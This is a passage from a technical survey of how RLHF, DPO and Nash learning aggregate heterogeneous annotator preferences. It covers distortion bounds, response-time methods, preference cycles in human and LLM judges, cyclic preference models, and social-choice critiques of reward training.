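| Proportional to the limits | 59.9% | 0.49 |

Proportionality reduced the win rate by about 17 percentage points. The differences were much smaller for a 3-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on general instructions. In a test with annotators of different levels of expertise, the proportional method reached an α of 0.143, compared with 0.132 for DPO. GPT-4.1 simulated the annotators and classified the model's responses, which made the measurement noisy.

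## Populations that pairwise comparisons cannot tell apart

Reward models, DPO, IPO and the Nash policy all start from the share of annotators who prefer one response to the other in each pair. Populations with very different preferences can produce identical shares. These methods then treat the populations alike, even if different responses would serve them best.

Suppose annotators compare two responses, y and y'. Each annotator assigns each response a utility, a number measuring how much they value it. Let d be an annotator's utility for y minus their utility for y'. The annotator chooses y with probability σ(d), so each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

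| Population | Utility difference d | Chance of choosing y | Overall share for y | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Divided | +1.046 for two thirds, −3.892 for one third | 74% and 2% | 50% | −0.60 |
| Mirrored | −1.046 for two thirds, +3.892 for one third | 26% and 98% | 50% | +0.60 |

On average, y' is better in the divided population and y is better in the mirrored one, but the comparisons split evenly in both. More annotators would only confirm the even split. A method that favours y gains as much in the mirrored population as it loses in the divided one.

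### Why the comparisons hide the average

The logistic curve flattens as utility differences grow. In the divided population, the minority's utility difference is 3.7 times the majority's, but it moves the choice probability only twice as far from one half (48 percentage points instead of 24). Two members of the majority therefore cancel out one member of the minority in the comparisons, even though their combined utility difference is only 2.09, compared with 3.89 for the minority member.

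Halpern and colleagues point out that the same problem arises for every non-linear link between utility and choice. If the link were linear, an annotator would choose y with probability 1/2 + c·d. The overall share choosing y would then be 1/2 plus c times the average difference, so the average could be calculated from the comparisons. A linear link is possible only if utility differences are bounded, because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

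If annotators always choose the response they value more, their comparisons contain no information about how strongly they prefer it. In the Pell Grant example, users gain an average of 1.2 points from seeing the information. If the low-income students gained only 1 point instead of 10, the comparisons would be the same, but users would lose an average of 0.6 points.

With a third response, the methods can clearly favour the wrong one. Suppose the divided population compares A, B and C. Two thirds of annotators value A 1.046 above B and B 1.046 above C, while the other third value A 3.892 below B and B 3.892 below C. Annotators split evenly between A and B and between B and C, but 59% choose A over C. The fitted reward therefore ranks A first and C last, and a Nash policy never produces C. But on average, annotators value C 1.2 above A.

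Each annotator's choices in this example fit the Bradley–Terry model, but the pooled choices do not, because the model would predict an even split between A and C. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a family of choice models that explains each person's choices need not explain the population's. The paper also shows why researchers usually take the average of individual rewards as the target. The same preferences are consistent with many different sets of individual rewards. Under weak conditions, only an affine combination of those rewards (a weighted sum plus a constant) can rank responses identically for all such sets. Using the lowest individual reward, for example, can produce different rankings for different sets.

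All these averages depend on comparing utilities between people. The minority in the divided population counts as having more at stake because its members choose y' 98% of the time. If that consistency reflects more careful annotation rather than higher stakes, the average of −0.60 overstates the harm of choosing y.

### How much average utility a method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure the cost of this ambiguity by a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the learned policy's. A distortion of 1 means that the method always does as well as possible, and a distortion of 2 means that it can lose half the achievable utility. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and an annotator prefers y to y' with probability σ(κ(u(y) − u(y'))), where κ measures how sharply choices respond to utility. (The paper calls this β,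 which here is the weight of the KL penalty.) The number of comparisons is unlimited. The main results use the quantity

D(κ) = (κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)),

which is close to κ/2 when κ is large.

If each annotator makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D(κ) when there are many responses. The Nash policy attains this bound. Without a KL penalty, RLHF's distortion is always higher than D(κ) and at most D(κ)². For large κ, RLHF's distortion is at least about κ, which is roughly twice the Nash policy's.

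| κ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash policy | RLHF, at least | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues use κ = 4.6 as an illustration and consider 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee.

### The population behind the lower bound

The proof that no method can beat D(κ) extends the two-response example to many responses. A minority of annotators value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The majority value the special response at 0 and each of the others at a small amount ε. The minority is just large enough that the annotators' choices split evenly on every pair.

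With κ = 4.6 and ε = 0.1, the minority makes up 18.7% of annotators. The special response then has an average utility of 0.187, and each of the others has 0.081. Annotators split evenly on every pair, so the data would look the same if any other response were the special one. A method can therefore only pick at random, and with many responses it almost always misses the special one. It achieves 0.081 when 0.187 was possible, a ratio of 2.30. As ε shrinks, the ratio approaches 2.34.

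If each annotator makes several comparisons, a method could in principle find the special response, because people who prefer it to one alternative tend to prefer it to the others too. But the bound still applies to any method that rarely chooses a response that loses to every other. Borda and the Nash policy both have this property, so they rarely choose the special response if it loses every comparison, even by a tiny margin.

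The proof that the Nash policy attains the bound is short. Write ū(y) for the average utility of y. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope in the utility difference is κ/4, and its average slope between a difference of 0 and a difference of 1 is κ/(4D(κ)). For any two responses, this gives

P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 ≤ (κ/4) · [ū(y) − ū(y')/D(κ)].

The same inequality holds for policies. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against every policy, including the one with the highest average utility, so the left side is at least zero when these two are compared. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most D(κ) times the Nash policy's. The proof for RLHF has to use the inequality twice, which gives D(κ)².

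### What a KL limit changes

When both players must stay within a given KL divergence of the reference policy, the Nash policy keeps the same guarantee relative to the best policy within that limit. RLHF's distortion can instead grow exponentially in κ.

Gölz and colleagues prove this with three kinds of response. With κ = 10, their construction gives the following utilities.

| | Share of annotators | a | b | c |
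|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 0.045% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 99.955% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | | 0.1 | 0.00045 | 0.9995 |

Annotators prefer a to b 73% of the time. Against c, however, b wins 0.050% of comparisons and a only 0.035%, because the minority strongly prefers b. If nearly all comparisons involve c, the fitted reward ranks b above a. If the reference policy also produces a and b equally often and almost never produces c, the KL limit lets training shift probability freely between a and b but keeps c rare. The RLHF policy then produces b almost every time, and its average utility is about 1/220 of what it would be if it produced a.

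The exponential growth matters much less at moderate values of κ. With κ = 4.6, the same construction gives a ratio of only 2.2, or about 6 if the minority is as small as the argument permits.

The example also needs c to dominate the comparisons while the reference policy almost never produces it. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, prove that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They study RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the learned scores can be. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency under the reference policy. If a response can be up to 100 times as common in one as in the other, B is 4.6. In a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion grows in proportion to κB, apart from logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match,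 the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. They conclude that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down. Developers can avoid the mismatch by collecting comparisons of the reference policy's own responses.

The results above assume that the two responses in a comparison are drawn independently. If they are not, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large for any κ, while the Nash policy's bound still holds. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that fits the Bradley–Terry model to users' comparisons of language models, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

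### What the assumptions contribute

Limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 caps how strong a preference can be in the flat part of the logistic curve, where stronger preferences barely change the comparison probabilities. Without an upper limit, a tiny minority could have so much at stake that no finite bound on distortion would hold. The lower limit of zero matters because distortion is a ratio. Adding 1 to every utility would leave the comparisons unchanged but bring every ratio closer to 1.

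The Bradley–Terry assumption matters even more, because it implies that people with weak preferences choose less consistently. In classical voting theory, where people always choose the option they value more, Borda's distortion is infinite, and even the best randomised rule's distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options. With Bradley–Terry annotators, the bounds do not depend on the number of options. But this result requires κ to be the same for everyone, and the model treats inconsistent choices as a sign of weak preferences when they may come from haste.

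### Asking each annotator more than once

A developer can learn more by asking annotators the same question more than once. If annotators compare y with y' twice and their answers are independent, they repeat their first answer 73% of the time in the divided population and 50% of the time in the indifferent one. The rate is also 73% in the mirrored population, so the developer learns that people disagree but not which response is better on average. A third comparison would show which is better, since 27% of annotators would choose y all three times in the divided population and 33% in the mirrored one. Real annotators would probably remember their earlier answers, so their answers would not be independent.

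Comparing different pairs can provide more information if preferences have a known structure. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that an annotator's utility for response y is θ · x_y, where x_y is the response's feature vector and the annotator's weight vector θ has length 1. They also assume that developers can find a pair of responses whose features differ in any chosen direction. One comparison per annotator is then enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

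If we draw a direction uniformly at random and replace it with the zero vector whenever an annotator does not prefer it, the average result points along that annotator's θ, by symmetry. Its length is the same for every annotator (1/π with two features). Averaging over annotators therefore gives a fixed multiple of the average θ, which determines every response's average utility.

This result is consistent with the two-response example, because fixing the length of θ rules out populations in which some people care more overall than others. An annotator who cares little about one direction must care more about another, and comparisons in all directions reveal which. How far the result applies to real annotators depends on whether they care equally overall.

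Even under these assumptions, one comparison per annotator does not reveal how much people disagree. Suppose half the annotators want longer answers and half want shorter ones, equally strongly. Every comparison splits evenly, as it would if they disagreed about formality instead. A developer who wants to avoid divisive answers could not tell whether to avoid extremes of length or formality. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for linear utilities with Bradley–Terry choices.

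Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per annotator remove this ambiguity by identifying the entire distribution of θ, and therefore any measure of welfare that depends on it. One comparison per annotator already determines the average of every polynomial in θ with only odd-degree terms. Even-degree terms, such as the square of a weight, are products of two odd-degree terms, and two answers from the same person determine the average of such a product. The result also holds when choices are random, including under the Bradley–Terry model.

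A single graded comparison, in which annotators report whether their preference is stronger than a threshold τ, also identifies the distribution for almost every τ between 0 and 1. However, developers must control the size of the feature difference as well as its direction. Many preference data sets already record the strength of each preference.

### Best-of-three choices

Asking for a favourite among three responses reveals which responses appeal to the same people. In the earlier example of dog lovers and cat lovers, choices split evenly between any two of "dog", "cat" and "feline". A population that ranks the three words at random would produce the same pairwise results. If people choose one favourite from all three, "dog" gets half the choices from the dog and cat lovers but a third from the population that ranks at random.

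According to Halpern and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues showed that, under suitable structural conditions, asking annotators to choose the best of three options identifies a model of their hidden utilities almost completely. The learning method must be able to use the information these choices add to pairwise comparisons, and the standard reward model cannot. Xu and colleagues showed that training it on favourites can make its ranking worse.

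### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to recover the average utility difference from one anonymous choice per person. It relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence follows a continuous-time random walk with drift v, equal to the person's utility difference. The person decides when the walk reaches b or −b. The probability of choosing y is σ(2bv), so the choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model.

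With b = 1/2, the model gives the same choice probabilities as the two-response example, but average response times distinguish the three populations. In the divided population, most annotators who choose y' have a strong preference, so as a group they take 30% less time on average than those who choose y. In the mirrored population, those who choose y are faster by the same amount, and in the indifferent population there is no difference.

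Echenique and colleagues derive a function w(t) that converts a response time t into a weight. If a choice of y counts as w(t) and a choice of y' counts as −w(t), the average for each annotator is exactly v. Averaging over the population then gives the average utility difference, whatever the distribution of preferences. The function depends on b, which they estimate from the fastest responses. They prove that the estimated average converges to the true average if everyone follows the model with the same b and utility differences are bounded. With linear utilities, the method also works when annotators compare different pairs, and distortion falls to 1.

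The shared b is a strong assumption, because a cautious annotator with a high b decides slowly and consistently even when the preference is weak. Reading time is also a problem, because two long answers take longer to read than two short ones, and the basic model treats all of that time as deliberation. An extension of the model allows for a separate processing time.

The test on real data involved 98 people choosing between a smaller reward on the same day and a larger one up to a year later. Echenique and colleagues compared the direction of the estimated average preference with the average of estimates fitted to each person separately. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity was about 0.998 using response times (an error of about 4 degrees) and 0.993 to 0.994 using choices alone (6 to 7 degrees). Ignoring response times therefore made the estimate only slightly less accurate in this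 data set. Standard preference data sets for language models do not record response times, so nobody has yet measured the benefit there.

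## How often real preferences break the reward model's assumptions

The counterexamples stipulate their preferences, so they can't show how often real preferences look like them. Liu and colleagues prove that cycles are nearly certain when a small panel ranks many responses, but only under strong assumptions about how people rank. The real frequency is hard to measure because careless choices also produce cycles. A judge who tosses a coin for each of three pairs produces a cycle a quarter of the time. If a judge has a consistent ranking but independently contradicts it on each pair with probability e, the probability of a cycle is e(1 − e), so an error rate of 10% produces cycles in 9% of triples.

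### Cycles within one person

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky asked people to choose between pairs of gambles from a set of five, which ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Neighbouring gambles had such similar odds that people tended to choose the larger prize. When they compared the first gamble with the last, the difference in odds was obvious, and they tended to choose the better odds. Someone who follows this pattern prefers each gamble to the next but the last to the first. Tversky had eight students compare each pair 20 times, and most of them showed the pattern. He had picked those eight from 18 because they seemed prone to it, so the experiment did not measure how common such cycles are.

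Later analysts questioned even these cycles. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data and found a statistically significant violation for only one of the eight students. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), asked whether a person's choices could come from switching between consistent rankings. A consistent ranking satisfies at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so someone who switches between such rankings must satisfy

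P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2.

They repeated Tversky's design with 18 new participants and found that conditions of this kind fitted nearly all the choices.

In the cycle example, the three probabilities are 2/3 each and add up to exactly 2, so one person who picked one of the three rankings at random before each choice would produce the same probabilities as three separate groups. Regenwetter and colleagues' result suggests that people's preferences are consistent at any given moment, but the reward model still can't order the three responses, whether the choices come from one person or three groups.

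Michael Birnbaum objected that totals over many choices can hide cycles and the test wrongly treats repeated choices as independent. David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna reported stronger evidence of cycles in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (2018). They built lotteries like non-transitive dice, so that each lottery would probably pay more than the next one in the loop. For some sets of lotteries, a cycle was the most common pattern of choices, and random errors around consistent preferences did not explain it. Like Tversky, they chose options likely to produce cycles, so neither experiment shows how often people's preferences among chatbot answers form cycles.

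### Pooled human judgements

There is little direct evidence about cycles in pooled human judgements of model outputs, because few data sets have enough people compare the same three responses. A cycle requires a majority in each of the three pairs. Telling a two-thirds majority from an even split takes about 70 comparisons of the same pair, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the majority. A 55% majority takes about 780.

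Larger data sets do not necessarily help to find cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. Its largest source consists of preferences inferred from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score. These labels cannot form a cycle because the scores put the comments in a single order.

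People's repeated choices between other things suggest more than one ordering. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. They fitted a mixture of rankings to the pooled choices and found three, weighted 59%, 26% and 15%. The first favours sparing children and pregnant women, and the second favours sparing high-status people such as doctors and executives. A single Bradley–Terry reward generally cannot fit such a mixture exactly, but the analysis does not show whether any majorities form a cycle. The losses in agreement that Dong and colleagues measured on Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench also suggest some misfit, though part of it may come from their fitting procedure.

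### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models instead of people to compare responses, both for training and for benchmarks. Researchers can have a model compare every pair of responses, so it is much easier to measure how often the comparisons form cycles.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers from sets of three chatbots. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested two Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback, a large collection of AI-rated responses. It also used HelpSteer2 but reports no rate for it. Jahan and colleagues tested three judges on long answers.

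| Study | Judge | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, Ruis and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | 7.6% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 10.8% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |

The studies count cycles differently, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies. For example, Jahan and colleagues test a triple only if the judge's first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. A judge choosing at random would produce a cycle in half of these triples, compared with a quarter of all triples. All of the judges in these studies are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

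Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's rate of non-transitive preferences was lowest, at 4.0%, when the first chatbot was clearly better than the second and the second clearly better than the third. It was highest, at 8.5%, when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate hardly changed and was close to the 25% expected from coin tosses. The researchers suggest that the model could not tell the answers apart.

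GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on individual instructions, but the cycles disappeared when Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged its preferences over all the instructions to compare 20 chatbots. The strength of the preferences was still inconsistent, so ranking chatbots by their win rate against one baseline gave different results depending on which baseline was used. Comparing every pair and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. A single score per chatbot therefore worked well for ranking them.

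### Noise and position bias

Judges with a consistent ranking could still produce all of these rates by making errors. By the formula e(1 − e), GPT-4-Turbo's rates match an error rate of 4% to 9% per pair, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's match 30% to 35%. Errors should also be more common when answers are similar, and GPT-4-Turbo did produce more cycles in those cases. The researchers set the judges to give their most likely answer, so most of these errors would recur if the judges compared the same pair again. If the cycles are mistakes, developers would want a reward model to smooth them out.

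Judges also pick winners between responses that may deserve a tie. Tripathi and colleagues asked four models to judge pairs of responses that followed the instructions equally well but differed in tone or wordiness. The models gave both responses the same score 85% to 93% of the time when scoring them separately, but declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time when comparing them directly, even though the prompt allowed ties. If minor differences decide these choices, cycles can appear among responses of equal quality.

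Position bias is another possible cause of cycles. A judge that always picks the first response shown would choose A from A–B, B from B–C and C from C–A, which is a cycle. Xu, Ruis and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which would turn such a judge's choices into even splits. The rates in the table remained after this correction, and they conclude that position bias contributes to cycles but is not the only cause. Rewording the question does not seem to help much either. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that earlier work tried six prompt templates with limited success.

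### Several orderings within one model

Chawla and colleagues designed a test to separate sampling noise from real inconsistency. They repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which joke was funnier, whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, which US city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and used four versions of each prompt.

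Suppose each item has a fixed score and every choice adds independent noise to the scores. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as either:

P(A ≻ C) ≥ max(P(A ≻ B), P(B ≻ C)).

The researchers measured how far the models' choices fell short of this condition on average. They compared this shortfall with that of simulated choices from a single set of scores, where the probability of choosing an item could rise with the score gap in any way. The models' shortfall was larger in nearly all cases. The difference remained significant in every reported case when the researchers fixed both the prompt and the order, so changes in prompt or order don't explain it. But it was sometimes tiny, ranging from 0.02 to 9.2 percentage points across models and tasks.

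Preferences can fall short of the condition without forming a cycle. In the compromise example, A beats both B and C, but only 55% of annotators prefer A to C while 95% prefer B to C, which breaks the condition. Chawla and colleagues' measure would not count this case because it orders each triple by Borda score, which puts B first.

To explain the inconsistency, they propose that a model switches between several consistent orderings. In their mixture model, each choice first selects ordering k with probability π_k. It then prefers item i to item j with probability

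α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · σ(θ_ik − θ_jk),

where θ_ik is item i's score in that ordering and α_k is the chance of a coin toss. The effective number of orderings, which counts rarely used ones for less, ranged from 1.0 to 4.9. The mixture predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

Different orderings do not always represent different values. When ranking US cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest, third in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one. Populations have only one correct order, so here the mixture of orderings reflects persistent confusion about Denver.

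The mixture does not explain every result. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, it used essentially one ordering, although the test had rejected a single ordering there too. As in the human experiments, no mixture of consistent orderings can produce a cycle whose three probabilities add up to more than 2. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar patterns and that they have no independent evidence for the orderings.

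### Preference models that can represent cycles

If cycles matter in practice, a model that can represent them should predict preferences better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that gives each response k pairs of numbers, (u₁, v₁) to (u_k, v_k), instead of one score. The predicted preference is

P(y ≻ y') = σ(Σ [u_l(y) · v_l(y') − v_l(y) · u_l(y')]),

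where the sum runs over l from 1 to k. With k = 1, this is the formula that Bertrand and colleagues proposed for rating players, but a language model computes the numbers from the text. Setting u to the reward and v to 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model.

One pair of numbers per response is enough for the cycle example. If A, B and C are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 0.89, the formula predicts that two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. With k pairs of numbers per response, the model can represent any preferences among k responses, as long as annotators aren't unanimous about any two of them. It processes each response once, whereas an ordinary preference model has to process every pair of responses (45 pairs for ten responses). Swapping two responses exactly reverses the prediction, so their order can't bias it.

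Zhang and colleagues tested the general preference model on cycles they constructed from UltraFeedback, which rates each response on honesty, helpfulness, truthfulness and instruction following. They chose triples of responses whose ratings formed a cycle when the criterion changed between comparisons. The general preference model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, compared with 50.0% to 62.9% for a Bradley–Terry model. No reward could have predicted more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle, or 66.7%. Because the researchers tested both models on their training data and constructed the cycles themselves, the experiment shows that the general preference model can represent cycles, but not that annotators produce them.

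Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, model the two kinds of preference separately, adding an ordinary reward gap, r(y) − r(y'), to a cyclic term with the same form as the general preference model. This rests on a theorem that any table of log-odds can be split into these two parts. A response's reward is its average log-odds against all the responses, including itself, and the cyclic part is whatever remains. The compromise example splits as follows.

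| Comparison | Log-odds | Reward gap | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.20 | −0.78 | 0.98 |
| B over C | 2.94 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| C over A | −0.20 | −1.18 | 0.98 |

The reward part ranks B first, and the cyclic part restores A's narrow lead over B.

Huang and colleagues introduced the separate reward to handle a response that beats every member of a cycle, as in Liu and colleagues' four-response example. The general preference model can't represent this with one pair of numbers per response, because each response beats only those in the half-circle ahead of it, and the members of a cycle don't all fit in one half-circle. Huang and colleagues also argue that some cycles can't be handled with any fixed number of pairs, but their proof assumes particular positions for the cycle's responses. The same cycle can be represented using only the first pair of numbers, which leaves the second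 free for the dominant response.

On constructed data with a cycle and a dominant response, the combined model learned faster and reached higher accuracy than a general preference model with two pairs of numbers. The version with one pair never learned the cycle, as the theory predicts.

### Results on ordinary benchmarks

Gains on ordinary data are smaller and less consistent. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. When built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the general preference model averaged 82.3% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for Bradley–Terry. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 91.9% and 90.6%. Each general preference score is the best from four sizes of that model, while each Bradley–Terry score comes from a single model.

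RewardBench has only one comparison per prompt, so its test data contain no cycles. The improvement must therefore have another cause, such as easier training or better generalisation.

Huang and colleagues retrained all the models and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the main task is to pick the best of four responses. The table gives the best average accuracy for each type of model.

| Preference model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
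|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General preference model | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Reward plus cyclic part | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The general preference model barely differs from Bradley–Terry here, and adding the separate reward improves on Bradley–Terry by at most 1.7 percentage points. These gains can't be credited to modelling cycles alone, because the cyclic part may also have learned some ordinary ranking information, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The theory requires the numbers in that part to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged 0.13 and −0.51.

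Training chatbots against these models gives mixed results. Zhang and colleagues compared policies trained with the two kinds of preference model on AlpacaEval 2.0, using two training methods and two sizes of preference model. After three rounds, policies trained with the general preference model had higher raw win rates in all four settings but lower length-corrected ones. They also wrote longer answers, averaging up to 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for the corresponding Bradley–Terry policy.

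Huang and colleagues report larger gains on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts on which GPT-4-Turbo judges the responses. With preference models based on Gemma-2B, the win rate was 40.9% for Bradley–Terry, 42.1% for the general preference model and 46.8% for their full method. The full method also changes the training algorithm. In round t, it multiplies the reward gap by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part therefore has no weight in the first round and a weight of only 0.42 in the third and last, compared with 1.58 for the reward gap.

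## What the impossibility results imply for RLHF

Some researchers conclude from Condorcet cycles that RLHF cannot fully align a language model. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's preferences among responses contain cycles.
2. No reward can represent a cycle.
3. Aligning a model requires representing people's preferences.
4. Training on a reward therefore cannot fully align a model.

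Liu and colleagues defend this position most forcefully. They write that "RLHF-trained models will fail to effectively represent human preferences" because cycles are so likely in their model. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) had already applied theorems by Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen to RLHF. Sen's theorem implies that a collective rule that works for all possible preferences and respects unanimous ones can guarantee at most one person the right to decide their own affairs. By contrast, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF meets important voting requirements when developers collect data in the usual way.

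### Failures with and without cycles

The second premise is a theorem, but the first is less certain. Liu and colleagues' proof that cycles are nearly certain applies only when a small panel ranks many responses. Most measured cycles come from language-model judges and may be errors.

Preference cycles don't explain every failure of reward training. Liu and colleagues compare reward training with Nash learning in four cases, assuming no ties and a KL penalty close to zero.

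| Preferences | Reward-trained policy | Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model is exact | Condorcet winner | Condorcet winner |
| No cycle, but Bradley–Terry is wrong | Highest fitted reward, perhaps not the Condorcet winner | Condorcet winner |
| Cycle and a Condorcet winner | Highest fitted reward, perhaps not the Condorcet winner | Condorcet winner |
| No Condorcet winner | Usually one response | Mixture of at least three |

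The compromise example belongs in the second row, where reward training can miss the Condorcet winner even when majority preferences contain no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people.

### Whether alignment requires matching every majority

The third premise is the weakest. In the cycle example, whichever response a user receives, two thirds of annotators prefer another one. A preference model can represent this disagreement exactly but does not resolve it. Xiao and colleagues propose that responses with symmetrical roles in the preferences should be equally likely, and prove that reward modelling meets this requirement. In the cycle example, for instance, all the responses receive the same reward.

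A policy can also be good without matching every majority. In Liu and colleagues' four-response example, three responses form a cycle, but the fitted reward gives the Condorcet winner the highest score. Matching the majority can be harmful, as with the Pell Grant chatbot.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) warns that differences between voting and RLHF affect how voting theorems apply. Halpern and colleagues stress one such difference, which is that a reward model must generalise to responses, prompts and people outside its data. A theorem about a fixed list of responses does not show how well a reward model generalises.

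It is easier to defend the more modest premise that the model should favour a response if a majority prefers it to each of the others. Supporters of Borda would reject even this. But anyone who accepts it can argue against RLHF without relying on cycles, using the compromise example as the main evidence.

### One annotator per pair

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice if it can miss a Condorcet winner. They assume exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses, so every recorded preference probability is 0 or 1. Different annotators may judge different pairs, and one annotator's choices may form a cycle.

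Under this assumption, the fitted reward provably ranks the Condorcet winner first if the labels contain one. This response has won all its comparisons, so raising its score lowers the loss on each of them and affects no others. If the labels agree with a complete ranking, the reward also provably reproduces it. In both cases, the scores that minimise the loss are infinite unless training includes a penalty.

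Unanimity can still fail. If the three labels are A over B, B over C and C over A, the learned reward is the same for all three options, even though every recorded comparison of A with B favours A.

These guarantees concern the winner among the recorded labels, which may differ from the population's. In the compromise example, the result depends on who labels the three pairs:

| Labelling | A wins both its pairs | B wins both | C wins both | Cycle |
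|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random annotator labels all three | 55% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| A different random annotator for each pair | 30% | 43% | 2% | 25% |

With separate annotators, B is recorded as the winner more often than A, even though A is the population's Condorcet winner. The theorem then guarantees that training will reproduce this error.

Generalisation causes a further problem. Suppose the data contain thousands of similar questions, each with one label per pair, and the reward model treats them alike. It then fits the average of their labels, which recovers the original majorities of 55%, 55% and 95% and ranks B first. Xiao and colleagues' result applies to separate scores for each prompt, so it does not rule this out.

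Xiao and colleagues assume that each pair of responses gets only one label, which is only partly true in practice. They argue that a second label for every pair would double the cost of annotation, and they cite InstructGPT, whose contractors each ranked several responses. But many projects train on majority labels, which requires several labels per pair. Xiao and colleagues themselves call RLHF's consistency in practice "largely incidental", because it results from a limited budget.

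### Relabelling with the majority's choice

For data with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing each pair's labels with one label for the majority's choice. The loss becomes

−Σ 1[P(y ≻ y') > 1/2] · log σ(r(y) − r(y')),

where the sum runs over ordered pairs and the indicator 1[·] equals 1 if the majority prefers y and 0 otherwise. By the same proof as the Borda theorem, the fitted reward now ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Voting theorists call this the Copeland rule. If annotators rank all the responses and each response has its own score, the method respects unanimous preferences and puts any Condorcet winner first.

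In the compromise example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none. To keep the scores finite, we can add a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of their squares. The next table compares the two rewards and the policies they produce with β = 1 and a uniform reference.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.89 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Score after relabelling | 1.76 | 0 | −1.76 |
| Original policy | 34% | 52% | 14% |
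| Policy after relabelling | 83% | 14% | 3% |

Relabelling also removes the dependence on how often C appears among the sampled responses. A beats both alternatives, so with a small enough penalty it ranks first whether C is common or rare.

The method achieves this by discarding the sizes of the majorities. The new reward predicts that 85% of annotators prefer A to B, when only 55% do. If support for A fell from 51% to 49%, the label would reverse. The method also leaves cycles unresolved. In the variant with groups of 40%, 30% and 30%, each response wins one contest, so all three get the same score.

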